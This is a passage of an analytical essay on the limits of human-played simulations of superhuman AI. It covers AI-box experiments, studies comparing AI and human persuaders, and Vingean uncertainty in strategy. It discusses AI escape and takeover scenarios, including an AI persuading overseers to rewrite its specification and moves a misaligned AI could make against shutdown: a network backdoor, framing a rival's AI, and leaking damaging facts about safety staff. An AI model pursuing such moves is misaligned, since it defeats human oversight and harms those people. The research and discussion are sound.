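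Players are also self-selected. People who have played the AI describe it as exhausting and unpleasant, so few volunteer, and those who do tend to be confident or well paid. One commenter complained that many people wanted to be gatekeepers but too few would play the AI. Tuxedage raised his prices to deter people and was surprised by how much they would pay. The gatekeepers who got a game were mostly readers of the same website who had money to spare and were very curious about how they might lose. A laboratory would look for different qualities in someone guarding a dangerous machine.

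Most of the later gatekeepers didn't hold the belief the game was designed to challenge, that they could not lose to a superhuman AI. Tuxedage asked his gatekeepers how likely an "oracle AGI", a highly capable AI confined to answering questions, was to beat them in a similar game. Before playing, SoundLogic answered 30%, the anonymous gatekeeper 50% and Alexei 99%. Datawitch was already certain that a superintelligence could get out. Tuxedage noticed this problem and wrote that he wasn't sure he had changed anything, because his gatekeepers already believed they could lose to such a system. These players doubted only that a human could win as the AI.

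Gatekeepers seem to have been less likely to release the AI when they had more money at stake. All three who stood to lose between $10 and $40 released it, but only one of the five who stood to lose hundreds or thousands of dollars did. This is what you would expect if some gatekeepers give in because they have little to lose, and it makes the AI's wins in the low-stakes games weaker evidence about a real box, where a mistake could be catastrophic.

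Eight games are weak evidence, however, and money wasn't the only thing that varied. Alexei played under a rule change that favoured him, and the anonymous gatekeeper had studied what Tuxedage wrote about his earlier games. The stakes were also lower than they look. The winnings in Tuxedage's expensive games were to go to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports Yudkowsky's work, and some of the people who bid for a game might have been happy to give it the money anyway.

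### Where the rules depart from a real box

The short time limit and the gatekeeper's forewarning make the AI player's job harder than a real AI's would be. So do three other rules:

- The player has nothing real to offer. An actual AI might have an actual cure to trade.
- The player has to win over the one person with the authority to decide. Yudkowsky points out that if security were lax, a real AI could escape by persuading a night janitor with a mobile phone.
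- Only a deliberate release counts, whatever else the gatekeeper agrees to.

*I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* describes a game in which the last of these rules had an absurd result. By the end, the AI player had obtained the medical databases of the 500 top American hospitals and round-the-clock video from people's phones, and had got nanobots of its own design released into the atmosphere. The gatekeeper still won, because they had not said the words. The player recognised that a real AI would have been out. A game listed in the table as a loss for the AI may therefore have ended in disaster, and anyone who counts gatekeeper wins as evidence that boxes hold needs to know what the gatekeepers gave away.

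On the other side, the AI player controls the backstory and the test results, and faces a lone gatekeeper with nothing to lose. Two further rules make the job easier:

- The gatekeeper has to go on listening, and can't switch the machine off or threaten to destroy it the moment it argues for its freedom.
- The gatekeeper can't sleep on the decision. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the player may announce that a week has passed.

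Only the conditions that make the job easier weaken a lower bound, so it is no use weighing them against the handicaps.

Tuxedage's game against Alexei gives a rough idea of how much a particular rule can matter. Alexei, the gatekeeper, worried that an AI player who controlled the backstory could invent a world in which releasing the AI was plainly right, for example one whose developers had taken almost impossible care over safety. The two agreed that the gatekeeper would decide such facts instead. Alexei did not release the AI, and afterwards he was convinced that he would have lost under the usual rule. Tuxedage had expected the change to lower his chances only slightly and declined to use it as an excuse. If Alexei is right, control over the backstory decided the game, and a real AI would not have that control over the facts of how it was built.

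The rule about waiting may matter as much. After the game that SoundLogic lost, someone on LessWrong asked whether SoundLogic still stood by the release. After a fair bit of thought, SoundLogic said no, and described the willingness to release the AI as something like a phase, because it had lasted too long to be a momentary lapse. A laboratory that made its gatekeeper wait a week before acting might have prevented a release like that one. But a real AI could keep talking to the gatekeeper during that week unless the laboratory cut the channel.

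Tuxedage also changed the standard rules in the AI player's favour. Yudkowsky's protocol lets a gatekeeper reply to each argument with a single letter, or read other websites during the game. Tuxedage banned both because he thought they went against the spirit of the experiment. A commenter on *AI Box Experiment Are People Still Interested*, a later post from someone looking for opponents, noticed that Tuxedage's rules require the gatekeeper to stay engaged, but not the AI player. His wins and Yudkowsky's therefore came under somewhat different rules, which is another reason not to add them together.

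The same discussion also covered competition between developers, which no version of the game includes. A developer who boxes an AI less tightly will probably get more use out of it, so competition pushes developers to loosen the constraints gradually until the AI can escape without having to persuade anyone to release it.

### The dispute over secrecy

Yudkowsky gives two reasons for keeping the conversations secret. First, the players needn't fear embarrassment over the AI's trickery or the gatekeeper's stubbornness. Second, a sceptic who doesn't know what happened to the gatekeeper can't say "Oh, I wouldn't have been convinced by that." He thinks people who read how somebody else lost would find a reason why it couldn't happen to them and remain as confident as before.

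Yudkowsky predicted that readers would say "I would never do that!", and he seems to have been right. In the highest-rated comment on pinkgothic's 2015 account of a lost game, a reader recalled this prediction, then added that they would never do what this gatekeeper did if they were worried about an unfriendly AI.

A reader of a transcript who thinks "that wouldn't have worked on me" may be fooling themselves, since the AI player would have tried something else on them. But the reader may also have noticed that the gatekeeper gave in for a reason that has nothing to do with real AI. One commenter on *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* made this point, adding that for all anyone knows, the AI players persuaded their gatekeepers only to *say* that they had released the AI. Keeping the transcripts secret stops readers from fooling themselves in this way, but it also prevents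 valid criticism.

The harshest version of the complaint is that the games never took place. In Byzantine Laser's thread *The AI Box Experiment*, on the forum of the role-playing game *Eclipse Phase*, a user who identified as a scientist observed that two players vouching for each other prove nothing, because they might have colluded or been the same person. An academic who posts there as Arenamontanus knew some of the people involved and found them very sincere. Arenamontanus still wanted someone to run the experiment properly and publish it with sensitive passages blacked out, because until then academics could cite it only as an anecdote. But the people best placed to run it had already convinced themselves and preferred to work on other problems.

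Fabrication isn't the most plausible worry, since a person inventing a reputation for irresistible persuasion would be unlikely to report two defeats in the games with the most money on them, as Yudkowsky did. Tuxedage went further and let outsiders read some of his logs. MixedNuts, his first opponent, confirmed that the game with SoundLogic had followed the rules, and Alexei did the same for the game with the anonymous gatekeeper who beat Tuxedage. Years later, one of Datawitch's commenters proposed a similar check by a trusted reader. Such a check is easy to arrange and can rule out invented results and real-world bribes, but it can't settle whether the gatekeeper resisted as a real one would. People will judge that differently, and both readers had been Tuxedage's opponents.

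Publishing the logs would also change the games. Another of Datawitch's commenters predicted that the AI player would hold back out of embarrassment, while the gatekeeper would fight harder to avoid being known as the sucker who let the AI out. The AI player's restraint would be a loss, but the gatekeeper's extra resistance looks to me like an improvement, since someone who released a real AI would have to answer for it in public.

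Some evidence suggests that publishing details of past games helps gatekeepers. The anonymous gatekeeper who held out for five hours thought there was a large chance they would have lost if Tuxedage hadn't written in such detail about his previous games. Byzantine Laser hoped that a list of the methods that had worked would be a starting point for blocking them. Arenamontanus was less hopeful because the list would contain only what unaided humans can think of, and compared using it against a superintelligence to chimps building a trap for a human and testing it on other chimps. This objection seems to count against relying on such a list, but not against making one.

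Using a language model as the AI player would remove most of the case for secrecy. There would be no person in that role to embarrass, and researchers could run hundreds of games against paid strangers, announce the number in advance and publish every log. Controlled persuasion studies already resemble this. Clark describes one in *Import AI 414*, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than people at steering others towards both right and wrong answers. The gatekeepers would still know that releasing the AI would do nothing terrible. Using a model as the gatekeeper too would make the games even cheaper, but they would no longer test whether a person can hold out.

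### Confident predictions on both sides

The record shows only that some people who expected to hold out did not. SoundLogic gave Tuxedage a 1% chance of winning before their game and raised it to 10% after hearing stories about his earlier play, but still released the AI. Datawitch, who also lost, had at first dismissed Ra's challenge as a waste of time because the outcome seemed certain.

The AI players were no better at prediction. Tuxedage put his chance of beating Alexei at 90% and of beating the anonymous gatekeeper at 85%, and lost both games. The two gatekeepers had given him 2% and less than 1%. Afterwards, both were more impressed with his performance than he was. They felt they had nearly lost, and they put his chances against an average person at 80% and 90%, although he had won only one of his four games as the AI. Tuxedage wondered whether people who had paid $300 to play were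 persuading themselves that it had been worth the money. That possibility is a reason to prefer the results of these games to the players' testimonials, which are nearly always more dramatic.

Alexei had been sure of winning because he couldn't think of an argument that would persuade him. He now considered that a terrible way to estimate how likely he was to be persuaded, a lesson that doesn't depend on how good Tuxedage was. Yudkowsky had said much the same in *Shut up and do the impossible!* Someone else may think of an argument that would convince you, even if you can't.

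One genuine loss by a confident gatekeeper would establish that much, and the table very probably contains at least one. Such a loss wouldn't show that boxes are useless, or that a trained team with a waiting period would fail. But the lesson applies to people who have never heard of the AI-box game. A commenter on Datawitch's post argued that it matters to AI company staff who read a new model's output and decide whether to approve it for release. The commenter suspected that many of them would say nobody could talk them into approving the wrong model.

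## Persuasive power: what AI systems do that a human player cannot

Suppose the AI in a tabletop exercise wants Congress to vote against shutting it down. The AI player can argue with the participant who represents Congress. This is performed persuasion, the only kind that the AI-box experiment allows. The player can instead use declared persuasion, saying that the AI spends the next three months trying to persuade senators and their staff, and asking the facilitator to roll the dice.

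The result of performed persuasion depends on the listener's acting as well as the player's skill, because a participant playing the President may be unmoved by a speech but still decide that the President would have fallen for it. The facilitator can make declared persuasion as strong as they like.

The participant who thought AIs could take over by persuasion early in the AI 2027 exercise described how this might happen. An AI might have the wrong values but still obey its specification and let people correct it. It would be fairly safe as long as people decided what the specification said. But if it also advised those people, it could gradually persuade them to rewrite the specification to suit its own values, and its obedience would no longer protect anyone. The same participant doubted that real AIs would be so persuasive, and knew of no good tests of persuasion because realistic settings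 are hard to construct. However, several controlled studies have now compared human and AI persuaders, and their results can replace some of the guesswork.

### Debaters and canvassers against language models

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 7,000 people and 19,000 typed conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all older than Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. They were instructed to persuade by supplying information.

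The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, and the researchers paid them to prepare and offered a top prize of £1,000. The table shows how many points each group moved people relative to the control group, and how much further the AI moved them.

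| Human persuaders | Preparation | Average shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of research and 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

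The researchers found no exceptional individuals hidden by these averages. The highest individual estimate, for one of the coached debaters, was 4.0 points below the AI's average.

The coaching was generous. Debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about half as many factual claims again. Yet they became only about one point more persuasive, which could easily be chance. (The last row of the table compares them with the AI in the coaching experiment. Before coaching, they had trailed the AI in their own experiment by 6.0 points.)

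The AI normally replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took about 95 seconds to send 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, those that made more claims persuaded more, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones. So the AI's advantage probably comes from the amount of information it can supply, and the participants were poor at noticing when that information was false.

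The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised about 7p more per person and Claude about 21p more.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, people who had talked to Claude four and a half months earlier were no longer detectably more generous with a new bonus.

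### Weaker and contrary results

Earlier research had found no such advantage. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no overall difference between models and people, although results varied considerably between studies. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven tested a single written message, which gives a model no chance to answer objections. The average is therefore weak evidence about long conversations with recent models, but it is a warning that a model's advantage depends on the model and the setting.

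In the quiz experiment that Clark described in *Import AI 414*, the AI's advantage wore off. For *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to ten two-choice questions while a persuader argued for one answer to each. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for succeeding. Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. The difference was largest when the persuader argued for the wrong answer (45.7% for Claude and 35.4% for humans), though even Claude succeeded at that less than half the time.

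Claude started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders on the first question and lost roughly a point of that lead with each further question. The human persuaders' success didn't change. The quiz takers seem to have learned to distrust Claude. After they had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. No similar drop followed when they had resisted a human persuader.

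The researchers then tried another model, DeepSeek v3, and found no significant advantage over people overall, though it was better at arguing for wrong answers. This comparison is weaker because the human results came from the first experiment, and the researchers hadn't randomly assigned participants between the two experiments.

In a tabletop exercise, the AI may advise the same officials for two simulated years. If real officials sometimes catch their AI adviser misleading them, its influence may shrink, and a facilitator who rules on each attempt separately will miss this. However, the quiz persuaders were told to argue for wrong answers about half the time. An AI free to choose could give honest advice for months and mislead its user once.

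AI callers have also done clearly worse than human callers at getting people to do something costly. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese lender that used both to chase late payments. The lender randomly assigned some borrowers to AI or human callers for the first five days. By day five, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than human callers. People then took over all the cases and recovered most of the difference, but a gap of 0.8 points remained after a month and barely closed over the next eleven months.

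Borrowers were less likely to promise an AI that they would pay, and less likely to keep such a promise. Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise to a machine feels less binding, and that people mind less if a machine sees them behave badly. But the AI callers date from around 2021 and held shorter conversations than the human callers, so some of the gap may reflect poor software. Claude, in the charity experiment, was newer, wrote instead of speaking, and asked for less than a pound, so it is unclear which difference explains the contrast between the two studies.

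### Casting a better player does not help

In typed conversations with strangers about policy, human players are less persuasive than existing AI systems. Even a world debating champion playing the AI would be less persuasive than the models of early 2026, let alone a superintelligence. A player's failure to win over a minister in a typed exchange is therefore very weak evidence that an AI would fail too. If the player succeeds without relying on friendship or reputation, it seems reasonable to assume that an AI could do the same, at least for this skill.

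Most tabletop exercises are held in person, though, where the comparison is less certain. Speech would probably shrink the AI's advantage by speeding up the human and slowing down the AI. A debater can say 54 words in about 20 seconds, while an AI would need around two minutes to say 294 words aloud. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that rapport and standing may matter more in person, and that their persuaders were all strangers to the people they tried to persuade. Experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians might do better than debaters. A human who plays the AI and has a good reputation among the other participants may therefore be more persuasive in the room than an AI would be over a loudspeaker. But real officials are likely to deal with AI systems mainly by reading the memos and answers the systems produce.

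A player could partly close the gap by preparing long briefing papers before the game. The experiments didn't let human persuaders paste in prepared text, which may have held them back. But a tabletop exercise gives the player far fewer facts to use than the experiments did. A model arguing about British policy in 2026 can draw on a whole country's statistics and history, while the person playing an AI in a fictional 2028 has perhaps a few pages of scenario, which is too little to support an argument with 37 facts. If the player invents the missing facts on the spot, Alexei's objection to letting the AI player control the backstory applies.

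Declared persuasion avoids this because nobody has to supply the argument. Facilitators can also now base some of their rulings on measurements. Among participants who at first opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. A facilitator might reasonably give the AI even odds of changing an ordinary voter's mind about a tax question in one conversation, but those odds would be far too high for persuading a general to ignore an order.

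### From changing a mind to breaking a duty

The general would be risking a career and perhaps prison, whereas the participants in these experiments risked a pound or nothing. They also had no reason to resist, since changing your mind about a policy after hearing new arguments is not a failure. An obliging person might even do so just to end the conversation pleasantly, although some of the AI's effect lasted for months, which suggests that politeness doesn't explain all of it. A gatekeeper, or a civil servant with access to secrets, has by contrast agreed in advance not to do a certain thing, whatever anybody says.

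People's existing knowledge and beliefs also matter. The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. Officials usually know a lot about the decisions they are responsible for, and they can ask a colleague, which participants in a private chat could not do.

Researchers can raise the stakes only so far to close this gap. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that causing real harm in an experiment would be unethical. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using invented investment funds, food supplements and campaign groups. The control group read information cards arguing for one side, so the study doesn't compare AI with human persuaders, but it does measure several steps between an opinion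 and an action.

On public policy, the model was better than the cards at changing beliefs and at getting people to agree to sign a petition. It was not detectably better at getting them to give up part of a bonus of about $3. On investments, it did get more people to put money into what it recommended. On health, when the researchers gave the model a side to argue for but didn't tell it to manipulate anyone, it was worse than the cards at strengthening opinions that people already leaned towards. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries on most measures. Because persuasion varied this much between health and investments, these results are a weak basis for predicting whether a model could persuade someone to launch nuclear weapons.

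None of this shows that officials are safe. The AI's effect faded over several months, which is reassuring about elections but much less so about a decision that nobody can reverse. A gatekeeper may come to regret releasing the AI, as SoundLogic eventually did after an AI-box game, but by then the AI is already out. Averages are also the wrong measure when an AI needs to persuade only one person. In the quiz experiment, some participants followed Claude's advice on one question in ten and others on all ten. An AI that can approach everyone with access to a system can look for someone who is likely to comply.

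An AI may also never have to ask anyone to break a duty, because it can persuade people that their duty is to do what it wants. In the scenario above, the staff rewrite the specification because they come to believe that the new wording is better. This change of opinion about a policy, after a conversation with a well-informed adviser, is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues measured. Their results are therefore better evidence about an AI that works through advice than about one that asks its guard to release it. Unlike the people in the experiments, the staff would have a professional interest in checking the AI's claims, although they might well use the same AI to check them.

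### A separate conversation for every listener

The canvassers in the experiments had held a median of about 10,000 conversations each in their careers. At 14 minutes per conversation, that is more than a year of full-time talking. With enough computing power, copies of one model could hold all 10,000 conversations at once and finish in about 15 minutes, while a person playing the AI has time for only two in a half-hour turn.

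Other participants also see the player's conversations, or at least know about them. If the AI player leaves the room with the Chinese delegation, everybody else notices. A model that advises both the American and Chinese governments can privately tell each something different, and can do the same with every legislator, journalist and member of a laboratory's safety team. The targets would have to compare notes to find out. A human player who tries this has to remember what they told each person, and can reach only about a dozen people.

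An AI system could also tailor each of these conversations to its listener, but how much this adds is unclear. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people took part in short online debates against either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. With these details, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4% of the comparisons that weren't tied. Without them, it was not significantly more persuasive than a human. The details did not detectably help human opponents.

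The experiment doesn't establish that the personal details made GPT-4 more persuasive. In September 2026 the researchers published an *Author Correction* to fix a calculation error, and the difference between GPT-4 with the details and GPT-4 without them is no longer statistically significant. The original result had looked like good evidence that models can exploit personal information in a way that people can't, but even in that analysis, GPT-4's advantage over people was uncertain on topics where opinions were strongest.

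Other research on personalisation is divided. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages written for a person's psychological profile were more persuasive than general ones, whereas earlier experiments by Hackenburg's group found only small effects. All of these experiments used fairly crude information, such as a short survey. An assistant that had handled an official's correspondence for a year would have far more information, but none of these experiments tested that. Ra's knowledge of Datawitch before their AI-box game is a closer parallel, but it gave Ra an advantage over only one person.

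For now, the number of conversations an AI can hold seems a safer reason than personal tailoring to expect it to be more persuasive than a human player. But an AI still has to reach its listeners. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that platforms may demand proof of identity and that few people outside a paid study will argue about policy with a stranger for 14 minutes. Officials who use an AI adviser at work already talk to it, so this obstacle protects them less than it protects the public.

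No player can act out a campaign on this scale, so in a game someone has to declare that it happens. A facilitator ruling on the effect of a million conversations can start from a shift of about 13 points in each, most of which disappears within ten months. The effect of a tenth conversation with the same person is still a guess. Repeated conversations might renew the shift, or the listener might grow wary, as the quiz takers did.

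## Strategy: whether a player can find the moves of a more capable mind

A facilitator can rule that an AI has won over a million voters, but the AI player still has to decide what the AI should have them do. This is hard because a person who could reliably think of a superhuman strategist's plans would also be a superhuman strategist.

Science fiction writers met this difficulty first. Vernor Vinge published "Bookworm, Run!" in 1966. He thought the important story would be its sequel, about the first human with amplified intelligence, but he never wrote it. He once tried something similar, and the editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge recounted this in his 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, and the passage now opens *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital.

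*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes the same problem spreading among science fiction writers. Those who tried to work out in detail what technology might do had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge expected people in other creative fields to run into it too, and designers of tabletop exercises now have. In his own fiction, he mostly avoided the problem. In an interview with Strange Horizons, he mentioned two ways of doing so that aren't available to someone playing a superintelligence: setting a story after a disaster that destroys advanced technology, and inventing regions of space that limit how far progress can go.

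A novelist also has two advantages over an AI player. The novelist can spend a month on a remark that a brilliant detective makes at once, and can arrange the crime so that the detective is right. The AI player has half an hour, and the other participants are trying to make the player's plan fail.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

A novice playing chess against the world champion knows who will win but not how. Yudkowsky calls this "Vingean uncertainty". Arbital explains it with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't do that, but they knew that it would try to win, and they could predict the result of its moves better than the moves themselves.

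A reader of Arbital's companion entry, *Vinge's Principle*, objected that someone could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through all its calculations on paper. That is true in principle, but the moves would come from Deep Blue's calculations rather than the person's own chess skill, and a tabletop player has no such calculations to follow.

The encyclopedia entry adds a thought experiment that raises a problem for the AI player. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer writes down how likely each legal move is. These estimates can easily be well calibrated, meaning that moves given a 5% chance turn up 5% of the time. If there are 20 legal moves, the observer can give each of them 5%. Now imagine a second player, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random using the observer's estimates. On any single turn, the observer gives both players' moves the same probabilities. Yet Deep Blue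 will beat the observer and RandomBlue will probably lose, because Deep Blue picks its moves for reasons the observer can't see.

A person playing the role of a superintelligence does something similar to RandomBlue. They think of a few plausible plans for such a system and pick one. They will do better than RandomBlue because they can pick the plan that looks best to them instead of choosing at random. But they are using human judgment to choose, so they will still play at a human level even if their beliefs about superintelligence are reasonable.

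A surprising move also means different things from the two chess players. If Deep Blue makes a move that the observer thought unlikely, the observer should expect to do worse than before, because the program has probably found something the observer missed. If RandomBlue makes the same move, the observer should expect to win sooner. This makes it hard for a facilitator to judge a bizarre plan from the AI player, because the plan would be a bad sign for the humans if it came from a real superintelligence but is more likely to be a mistake when it comes from a human player.

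The player can still get the broad strategy right. According to Arbital, people can sometimes be surer of an intelligent agent's methods than of its goals. Someone who found a giant alien machine could recognise its superconducting cables as an efficient way to move electricity without knowing what the electricity was for. Similarly, a person playing a power-seeking AI can be fairly confident that it would want more computing power and would want to prevent its own shutdown. It is much harder to guess how it would do either.

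Knowing that an AI is cleverer than its opponent isn't enough to predict who will win. The starting position also matters, since a chess champion who starts without a queen can lose to a good club player. And superior intelligence doesn't help in a very simple game like noughts and crosses, where anyone who knows the right moves can hold a superintelligence to a draw.

Governing a country is at the other extreme. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't knock over the board. Chess has a list of legal moves, but neither a government facing a superintelligence nor the person playing the superintelligence has one, so the best move may not be among the options they consider.

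### Move 37

Go has a famous example of a move that experts would not have chosen. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. It had learned first from thousands of games between human experts and then from playing against versions of itself. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* gives the program's 37th move in the second game a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used. According to a Go professional quoted by Google Arts & Culture, this was AlphaGo's own estimate of how likely a player was to choose the move, and no experienced human would ever have played it. The move helped AlphaGo win the game.

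If the organisers had put a strong professional in AlphaGo's place that day, with instructions to play as a superhuman program would, Move 37 would almost certainly not have appeared. Spectators would have seen an excellent game of human Go and learned nothing about the moves a superhuman program would have found.

The 1 in 10,000 figure measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was, and many terrible moves are just as unlikely. Humans also occasionally find brilliant, unlikely moves. In the fourth game, Lee played one that Google DeepMind also puts at 1 in 10,000, and it helped him to his only win of the match. So the best human players can sometimes surprise a stronger system, but they can't do it on demand.

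AlphaGo's discovery may have involved some luck as well. Bailey argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the program must have learned the value of the move by playing against itself. Training involves a lot of randomness, so a second AlphaGo that had studied the same human games might never have explored such moves. If that's right, two equally capable systems can have different blind spots, and it makes no sense to ask the person playing the AI for *the* superhuman move. A real AI would find some of the moves that people miss, but nobody can predict which ones.

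### What people can learn once they have seen it

Fan Hui, a three-time European champion who was advising the AlphaGo team, didn't know at first what to make of move 37. After about ten seconds, he saw how it connected with the 18 black stones AlphaGo had already played. He probably would never have found the move himself, but he could follow the idea once he saw it.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested this kind of learning in chess using AlphaZero, a later DeepMind system that taught itself the game without studying human play. The researchers looked inside the system for patterns that corresponded to ideas about chess, and collected positions in which AlphaZero's choice of move depended on one of these ideas. Four grandmasters first tried to find AlphaZero's moves unaided, and solved between 0% and 38% of the puzzles. After studying the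 lines AlphaZero would have played, they solved between 42% and 58% of new puzzles based on the same ideas.

Four people are too few to measure the effect precisely, and practice alone may explain part of the improvement. The researchers had kept only ideas that another AI system could learn from examples, so the study can't show that people could learn the rest. Even with this selection, the teaching failed in a case that Schut and colleagues describe.

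Some evidence suggests that the ideas left out matter. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a neural network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. The network may therefore owe much of its strength to patterns that chess books don't name. People might still be able to learn those patterns, but the finding suggests that the easiest lessons to extract aren't necessarily the most valuable.

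The evidence from Go covers far more people. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the program simulated 10,000 patterns of play and compared the player's chance of winning with the chance after the program's own best move. Although professionals had every reason to look for better moves, the quality of their moves hardly improved for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs the following year.

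The players seem to have learned ideas they could apply in new situations, rather than just memorising what the programs did. Move quality rose even among the 60% or so of moves that differed from the program's first choice. It also rose between moves 21 and 50, although by move 21 nearly every game has reached a sequence that nobody has played before. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's preferred line improved too, and a memorised sequence would no longer help there.

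They also became better at finding new moves. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that made it differ from earlier games. Before the superhuman programs arrived, these novel moves scored on average 0.61 points lower on the study's quality index than other moves. Afterwards, in games up to 2021, they scored only 0.09 points lower.

The earlier figure is relevant to the facilitator with the bizarre plan because even professionals' novel moves were, on average, worse than their familiar ones until people had a better player to learn from.

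The Go program KataGo rated the moves for this evidence, so some of the measured improvement may reflect players adopting a style that KataGo rates highly. The timing of the improvement also doesn't prove that Go programs caused it. A second study, described in University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go*, analysed nearly 750,000 moves and also found that professionals made better decisions when they used strategies suggested by AI. However, Scientific American cautions that the improved players may still not be good enough to beat superhuman programs consistently.

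Recognising a good strategy is therefore easier than inventing one, at least in board games. A tabletop exercise could take advantage of this. If the person playing the AI arrives with plans collected from hackers, former spies and political organisers, they will have ideas they would not have had alone, and the other participants may be able to tell which are good.

But Go players can learn from much better feedback than strategists can. They can see an idea in hundreds of games, have a program play out any alternative, and know who won by the end of the evening, whereas strategists can't replay an event such as a coup. In a tabletop exercise, a plan is tested only by whether the facilitator believes it. If a player thought of the political equivalent of move 37, the facilitator might well take it for a blunder and rule that it fails. AlphaGo's move could succeed without anyone being convinced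 it was good. A game that depends on rulings can include a superhuman strategy only if someone in the room both proposes it and recognises it.

### Moves that never came up

In the AI 2027 forecast, a misaligned AI called Agent-4 comes under suspicion at the company that built it. A committee locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, and Agent-4 does nothing to stop it. A reader asked Daniel Kokotajlo why Agent-4 didn't act, since it was in charge of the company's cybersecurity and could presumably see the decision coming.

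Kokotajlo answered that Agent-4 might be excellent at AI research and not so good at corporate politics. The reader then listed seemingly low-risk things it could have done. It could have planted a backdoor in the company's network so it could escape even after a shutdown. It could have let a competitor steal its weights and blamed the other company's AI. Or it could have leaked damaging facts about the employees and committee members who cared most about safety.

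Kokotajlo replied that none of this had happened in the group's wargames, and he conceded that the reason might be "lack of imagination on the part of our players". He agreed that the strategies were plausible, though he thought the first two might be riskier than the reader supposed. He called the objection the best the group had received so far.

A human reader suggested these moves in a website comment, so the wargames had missed strategies well within human reach. They would probably miss even more of the strategies beyond it. Some players may also have thought of a backdoor and decided against it for the reason Kokotajlo gave, but a record of play would not show this because it contains only the moves players made. Designers could learn more by asking each person playing an AI to write down the plans they rejected and why.

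Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, explained in 1987 why such gaps are hard to notice. In an essay on war games, he wrote that no amount of analysis or imagination enables a person "to draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him" (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2020). He meant this as an argument *for* games, because an opponent can make moves that someone thinking through a crisis alone would not have thought of.

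This defence works well for the person playing the President, who may learn from the AI player about dangers they had never considered. It works less well for the AI's own moves. The other participants can surprise the AI player and provoke better ideas, but even a dozen people cannot list ideas that would never occur to any of them.

The results also depend on who the dozen players are. In the early 1950s, mathematicians and social scientists at RAND, the American research organisation, both helped create simulations called the "Cold War Games". According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. The games may have differed in other ways too, but anyone who saw only one set would have had a badly mistaken idea of what nuclear powers might do. Many of the players in today's AI exercises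 are AI researchers and policy staff, and fraudsters or intelligence officers might have the AI do quite different things.

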